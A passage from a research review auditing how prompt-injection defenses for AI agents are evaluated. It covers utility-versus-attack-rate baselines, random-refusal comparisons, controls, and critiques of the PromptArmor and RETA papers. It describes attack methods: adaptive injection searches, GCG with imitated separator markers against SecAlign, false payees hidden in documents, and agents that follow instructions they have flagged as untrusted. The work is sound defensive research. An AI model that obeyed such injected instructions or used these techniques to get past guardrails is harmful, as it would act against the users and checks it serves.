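Evaluators also need a baseline with no attack, because the attacker's goal is sometimes met without an injection. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports how often this happens alongside its attacks, and the rate was 3% in its paper-review task. A 3% ASR on that task would therefore not be evidence that the injection had any effect.

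### Utility at the same false-alarm cost

For images, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report clean accuracy, the accuracy when nobody is attacking. Defenses that reject suspicious inputs also need an ROC curve, which shows how many attacks the detector catches and how many harmless inputs it wrongly flags at each threshold. For agents, the counterpart of clean accuracy is utility measured without an attack.

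A detector with few false alarms can still disrupt many tasks. If it wrongly flags and deletes 1% of harmless texts, and an agent reads 20 texts per task, about 18% of tasks will lose at least one harmless text. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector catches 90% of injections, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each injection it catches. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, for images, any loss of accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are rare and errors do little harm.

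The table shows utility and search ASR for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Model Armor is Google's filtering service. The last column is calculated for an agent that refuses a fixed, randomly chosen share of user requests and handles the rest with no defense. Refusing 47% would lower utility from 74% to 39% and ASR from 100% to about 53%, since an attacker can't hijack a task the agent refuses.

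| Defense | Utility | Search ASR | ASR if the agent refused requests at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 97% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 79% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 78% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 53% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 53% |

PIGuard has the lowest ASR, but refusing tasks at random would have stopped more attacks for the same loss of utility. Random refusal would also have stopped more attacks than Model Armor, MELON and Protect AI at the same utility as each. These comparisons are approximate, because utility is measured on all of AgentDojo's user tasks and ASR on 80 scenarios that exclude the banking suite.

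How much PIGuard improves on random refusal at the same utility depends on the model and the attacker. On GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard's ASR was 49%, while random refusal would give about 56%. Against the fixed message on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard's ASR was 0%, while random refusal would give about 16%. A detector can therefore be useful against attackers who reuse known text, as Nasr and colleagues also say.

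To compare defenses fairly, an evaluator can first choose the lowest acceptable utility, say 70% for an agent that completes 74% of tasks undefended. They then adjust each detector's threshold on one set of harmless tasks until the agent reaches that utility, and check the utility on another set. Finally, they run a new search against each detector at its new threshold, because the best injection may have changed. PIGuard would have to flag much less text to reach 70%, which would probably raise its ASR. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small signs of robustness would survive such tuning.

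When defenses have no threshold to adjust, an evaluator can call one better only if it does better on utility or ASR and no worse on the other. By this rule PIGuard is better than Protect AI, with the same utility and an ASR 19 points lower. Protect AI's ASR leaves out the injection tasks it made impossible, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. MELON and Model Armor differ by only one user task and one point of ASR, which is too little to rank them.

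Evaluators can record what the defense did to learn why utility fell. *MetaPI* (2026), a tool that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, logs whether the defense blocked a tool call, stopped the run or rewrote a text, and whether the attacker needed any blocked call. It measures utility in separate runs with no attack.

It also reports two success rates. One includes every attack, and the other excludes attacks confirmed never to have reached the agent. If a defense often stops the agent before it opens the poisoned page, the first rate will be low, and the second will show whether the agent resists the injections it reads.

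### Specific and general goals

A targeted image attack tries to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, while an untargeted one accepts any wrong label. The untargeted attack is easier in principle, but Carlini and colleagues report that running a targeted attack for each wrong label sometimes works better than one untargeted search, so they recommend doing both.

Most prompt injection tests are targeted, because each scenario specifies one action the attacker wants. An untargeted test would count any harmful departure from the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that resisting many injections aimed at a few chosen outcomes doesn't show resistance to injections with other outcomes. For example, an injection might leave most of an answer intact and change one important fact.

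The choice of attack goals can change the result greatly. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to affect the agent's answer succeeded 41% of the time against Sonnet 5, compared with 8% for attacks that had to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Evaluators should report the two kinds separately, because the combined rate depends on the benchmark's mix of the two.

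Untargeted tests need the no-attack baseline even more than targeted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fails about a quarter of AgentDojo's user tasks without any attack, so a failed task alone isn't evidence of a successful injection.

### Releasing code that others can attack

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release their code and trained models, with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input. They note that the researchers who examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

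Published code for prompt injection defenses also helps automated attackers. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Releasing code could therefore help criminals, but a defense that fails once an attacker reads its code was relying on a secret that was easy to lose.

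People need an interactive tool as well as written material. For example, the contest page that Nasr and colleagues set up let participants type an injection, watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and see whether the attack had worked.

A release should also identify the exact system tested, since companies update hosted models. Wu and Lim recorded the model version with every call and treated any version other than the intended one as a failure. *MetaPI* stores each result under a code computed from the attack, the defense, the system prompt, the step limit and every model that could affect the outcome, so a change to any of them produces a new record.

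## Two published defense evaluations put through the checks

Athalye and colleagues offered their five warning signs as reasons to distrust an attack. Researchers who built later image defenses often concluded that a defense was sound if none of the signs appeared. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use this reasoning and gives a counterexample.

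### Image defenses that passed

The counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its inventors reported in 2019 that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a classifier with and without the noise on photographs from 100 classes, then attacked both versions with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 2/255. The plain classifier kept 65.44% accuracy and the noisy one 70.26%, so the noise seemed to help.

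They then averaged 25 gradients at each step, each computed with fresh noise, which cancels much of the randomness. Under this averaged attack, the noisy classifier's accuracy was only 62.70%, lower than the plain classifier's. At a budget of 4/255, the same three figures were 50.94%, 60.60% and 44.50%.

The five signs did not reveal this because the noise weakens all the gradient attacks. Ten steps still did more damage than one, so the results stayed in the expected order even though the accuracy figures were all too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients, and they warn that even this may not catch every case. The 2019 checklist already included averaging for randomized defenses, so an author who followed all of it should have found the problem.

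An attack can also fail when the gradient is usable. An image attack usually tries to raise the score of the best wrong class above that of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient of the difference between these scores has two parts, which can point in opposite directions. In the paper's toy example, the input is a single number, 0, which the attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing it lowers the correct class's score quickly, but it also lowers the wrong class's score, and at +2 the classifier is still correct. Decreasing it would succeed, but the attack follows the steeper slope and increases it.

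Methods for detecting obfuscated gradients don't catch this fault, according to Ma and colleagues. Their own attack follows one part of the difference at a time before it switches to the whole. They tried it on 17 defenses that use adversarial training, and on six of them it lowered the measured robustness by more than 2% compared with the best previous single attack. On four badly affected defenses, an attack that followed only the wrong class's score beat one that followed the full difference. The search with less information did better, as when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, but no checklist included this particular comparison.

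Papers on prompt injection defenses rarely report running the image checks, but readers can often apply some of them using the published numbers. The two papers below give enough detail to try.

### PromptArmor

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) place an ordinary language model between the agent and its data. (They are not the Shi and colleagues who tested Gemini.) This guardrail model checks each tool result for an injection and copies out any injected words it finds. A short program then deletes those words, and the agent continues with the rest. Two months earlier, in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, three members of the team had criticized other authors for leaving out adaptive attacks.

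The first PromptArmor test used four fixed messages on AgentDojo's 629 scenarios, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. A scenario counted as broken if any of the four messages worked, as the 2019 checklist recommends. The messages broke 54.53% of scenarios without a defense and none when PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 as its guardrail. The evaluation therefore passes the no-defense control for these messages.

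It also passes a broken-defense control, although the researchers ran it to learn how much the guardrail's instructions matter. They tried GPT-3.5 with and without a definition of prompt injection. Without the definition, GPT-3.5 missed 60.24% of the poisoned tool results and the messages broke 34.50% of scenarios. With the definition, the messages broke 6.84%. The fixed messages can evidently get through a poor guardrail, and the scoring program detects when they do.

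The reported ASR with OpenAI's o4-mini as the guardrail is 0.08%, but one scenario out of 629 is 0.16%, so this rate must come from a different way of counting.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues ran the adaptive test with AgentVigil, an automated attacker that some of them had helped to build. It uses fuzzing, a software testing technique that tries many varied inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. AgentVigil generates new injection templates and scores them by how often they succeed and on how many different tasks. The researchers ran it once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, kept the five best templates from each run, and tried both sets on both agents.

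| Agent used in the search | ASR without a defense | ASR with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.48% | 0.00% |
| With PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% |

Every comparison the table allows comes out in the expected order. With no defense, the search succeeds often, and more often than the four fixed messages, although AgentVigil probably ran on a different set of scenarios, since none of these rates corresponds to a whole number out of 629. Templates tuned on PromptArmor do slightly better against it than templates tuned without it, so the reversal seen in the Gemini tests does not appear here.

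The difference between 0.34% and 0.00% is too small to support much, however. AgentVigil learns from successes, and it had almost none against PromptArmor. Nearly every template would have received the same score, leaving little to guide the search and making the choice of the five best close to arbitrary. The templates from this run were also only about half as successful on the undefended agent. Hiding an injection from the guardrail may make it less effective, or the search may have lacked direction. The published results fit both explanations.

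The researchers don't report how many queries AgentVigil used or how success changed as it searched, so readers can't judge whether the search had converged. They left out white-box attacks, arguing that most agents run on models whose weights outsiders can't see. But they also tested guardrails built on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and the 32-billion-parameter version had false-alarm and miss rates close to zero. They could have run a gradient attack on that guardrail and then tried the resulting injections on GPT-4.1.

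The researchers also don't describe telling AgentVigil anything about the guardrail, so it had to adapt by trial and error. The most informative missing experiment would give a language-model attacker the guardrail's instructions and its answer after each attempt, on tasks where a document supplies details of the action. The researchers argue that a guardrail can notice injections that don't match what the user asked for. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, a false payee in that bill does match the request, and an injection of that kind got past PIGuard.

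A smaller experiment would first test AgentVigil against the GPT-3.5 guardrail. The fixed messages already break 6.84% of scenarios there, so a working search should break more. If AgentVigil can't, its 0.34% success rate against the GPT-4.1 guardrail is weak evidence that the guardrail is robust.

The GPT-4.1 guardrail wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results, so an agent that reads 20 clean results per task would have at least one flagged in about 11% of tasks. The researchers report utility only under attack, where it rose from 64.27% to 72.02% with the defense. Removing attacks is expected to raise utility on that measure. Measuring utility with no attack would show how much the false alarms reduce it.

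### Training an agent to check its own task

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called RETA. It teaches the agent's model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request. First, an attacking model writes injections against the undefended model. It earns a reward for each success and a further reward if its strategy differs from those behind earlier successes. The defended model then trains on the injections that worked.

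Before testing RETA, He and colleagues measured seven existing defenses, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. For each defense, they recorded the highest ASR among five fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average over the seven defenses rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 points. They conclude that fixed benchmarks overestimate robustness.

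The conclusion agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found, but this comparison exaggerates the evidence for it. The fixed attacks ran on 420 scenarios, while the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because searching on all 420 would have taken too many resources. To make the 40 challenging for a defense, the researchers picked scenarios in which at least one of six other fixed templates had already beaten the undefended model, so the adaptive attacks had an easier set. Even with no defense to adapt to, the highest ASR on Qwen3-4B was 46.2% on the 420 scenarios and 57.5% on the 40.

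A fair comparison would count how often the five fixed attacks succeed on the same 40 scenarios. If the 40 are part of the 420, as the description implies, He and colleagues already have those runs and would only need to recount the successes.

The way they chose scenarios provides an unusually good positive control, although they don't use it as one. Each of the 40 scenarios has an injection that works on the undefended model, so a good search should break nearly all of them. The table shows how many each adaptive attack broke.

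| Attack | Qwen3-4B, no defense | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | Llama 3.1 8B, RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Strategy | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Genetic Search | 23 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| AutoInject | 14 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| RL-Hammer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| PISmith | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The control fails because even the best attack, Genetic Search, missed 17 of the 40 scenarios on Qwen3-4B and 26 on Llama with no defense present. These misses are therefore due to the attacks. Genetic Search copies its main settings from Nasr and colleagues. Strategy, an attack from the test platform *PIArena* (2026), broke only one scenario on the undefended Llama model and two on the model with RETA.

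The size of the search is one likely reason. The four attacks with a stated limit had 80 to 260 queries per scenario, compared with 800 for Nasr et al. Genetic Search used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write the injections, while Nasr et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro. He et al. chose a version of the Qwen model with its refusal training removed. They explain that an ordinary model declines to write injections, which ends the search, and that an ordinary scoring model gives every attempt a zero. Genetic Search also started from only the text of the attacker's task. Starting it from the six templates would have guaranteed a success in all 40 scenarios, provided the templates worked again.

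Results for PIGuard point to the same weakness. A filter shouldn't make attacks easier, yet across the six attacks and two models, the measured ASR was higher with PIGuard than without it in 7 of 12 comparisons and equal in another two. With 40 scenarios per comparison, some of these differences are chance, but the average ASR on Llama was 18.8% with PIGuard and 14.2% without.

RETA still looks better than the alternatives. On Qwen3-4B, the six attacks succeeded 7 times in 240 tries against RETA, 30 times against MetaSecAlign, and 77 times with no defense. On Llama, the advantage over MetaSecAlign nearly disappears, with 9 successes against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign. Partial versions of the training serve as a broken-defense control. Genetic Search broke 50% of the scenarios when the model had trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% when it had trained on the varied injections without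 the reasoning, and 7.5% with the full method. The search therefore responds to the quality of the defense, and the ranking of the versions is credible even if all the rates are too low.

He et al. report that each of the six attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA. An attacker could try all six, but the paper gives no combined success rate. The 7 successes on Qwen3-4B could cover 3 to 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 7.5% to 17.5%. On Llama the range is 5% to 22.5%.

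The RETA evaluation also reports that successful attacks on RETA needed a median of 19 iterations on Qwen3-4B, against 11 for MetaSecAlign, and presents this as a sign that attackers must search more widely. The RETA median covers only 7 successes and leaves out the 233 failures. It also mixes attacks that count iterations in different units, so it can't support that conclusion.

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials, but the description given to Genetic Search didn't mention RETA or its reasoning step. It only identified the target as an AgentDojo agent and listed what an attacker could observe. An attacker who knew about the reasoning step could write text that makes the harmful action look like part of the user's task. In reviewing failures, the researchers found that the trained model sometimes labels an instruction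 as untrusted and then follows it anyway, which suggests another way to attack it.

He and colleagues also run no white-box attacks, because they treat adaptive prompt injection as a black-box problem. But they have the weights of both the undefended and the trained model, which is all Yang and colleagues needed to attack SecAlign by mixing the two.

The most informative experiment would be to repair Genetic Search and rerun it. He and colleagues could start it from the six templates, raise its query limit until it breaks nearly all 40 scenarios on the undefended model, and then run it against RETA with a full description of the method. If the ASR stayed at 7.5%, the claim would be far stronger.

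### The results side by side

| Check | PromptArmor | RETA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% success with no limit on ε | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| No-defense control | Passed | Failed |
| Broken-defense control | Passed with fixed messages, not reported for AgentVigil | Passed |
| User-request control | Not reported | Unnecessary, since templates had already broken every scenario |
| Success rises with attempts or length | Not reported | Not reported |
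| Search beats fixed attacks | Can't be judged (0.34% and 0.00%) | Can't be judged (different scenarios) |
| Search beats random rewording | Not reported | Not reported |
| Doubling the search changes little | Not reported | Not reported |
| White-box at least matches black-box | Not reported | Not reported |
| Search on the defense at least matches transferred injections | Passed, by a tiny margin | Not reported |
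| Aware attacker at least matches unaware one | Not reported | Not reported |
| Best attack counted for each scenario | Done for fixed messages | Not reported |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Utility without an attack | Not reported | Passed (60.8%, against 61.9% undefended) |

Both teams set the models' temperature to 0 to make results reproducible, which may be why neither reports repeated runs. Luck still affects the search at temperature 0, because a different random start can lead to different injections. Neither team explains why it left out the curves of success against effort, which would have needed no extra experiments because a search records its successes as it runs.

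It is hard to know how typical these gaps are because reviews of the field describe them without counting them. Deep and colleagues write that most evaluations use fixed attacks, but they give no figure. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* names four defenses whose authors did not test against adaptive attacks, including SecAlign and the instruction-hierarchy training that OpenAI used for GPT-4o mini. Narisetty and colleagues point out that two surveys from 2026 catalog defenses and their weaknesses without running a standard adaptive test. *PIArena* ran such a test, and its adaptive attack succeeded more often than fixed attacks against nearly all the defenses it covers. It also found that defenses that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

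### Which checks could tell a weak attack from a strong defense

The no-defense control gave the clearest result in the audit, but only for RETA, where the researchers had picked scenarios they knew an attacker could win. With an ordinary mix of scenarios, an ASR of 57.5% on an undefended model would look reasonable. PromptArmor's 70.48% comes from such a mix, so it shows that AgentVigil works but not how many breakable scenarios it missed.

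An attack can pass the no-defense control and still be too weak to test the defense properly, as *AutoDojo*'s fixed message was against PIGuard. *A Critical Evaluation* includes a second example. It tested SecAlign with GCG, the gradient search, using varied instructions instead of the single "Print exactly Hacked!" that SecAlign's inventors had mostly used. Against an undefended Llama-3 model, GCG scored a perfect 1 on both of the paper's benchmarks, meaning that the model always did the attacker's task correctly. Against the SecAlign version, it scored 0.24 on one and 0.72 on the other. Giving the search imitations of the special markers that SecAlign uses to separate instructions from data raised the scores to 0.46 and 0.88. Both versions of the search had scored 1 without the defense, so the control could not show that the first was weaker.

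In the same experiments, comparing aware and unaware attackers reveals a case where the aware attacker did worse. When the researchers added the imitation markers to a hand-written template, its score fell from 0.06 to 0.04 against SecAlign on the first benchmark, and from 0.52 to 0.31 against the undefended model. They suspect that the longer template confused the model. The drop on the undefended model shows that the new template was a worse attack, so its low score against SecAlign is not evidence that the defense works.

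Comparing two attacks was least useful when both almost always failed. PromptArmor's attack success rates were 0.00% and then 0.34%, which either a blind search or a sound defense would produce. The RETA paper's comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks failed for a different reason, because the scenarios changed along with the attack. As expected, the success rate was higher for adaptive attacks (41.8%) than for fixed ones (21.7%), but the adaptive attacks missed scenarios that a fixed template could break.

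The broken-defense control can still help when every attack scores near zero, if the evaluator runs it with the same search that failed against the full defense. He et al. did this with Genetic Search, so readers can see the attack succeed less often as the defense improves. Shi, Zhu et al. ran their weakened guardrail only against the fixed messages, which leaves AgentVigil's near-zero result unexplained.
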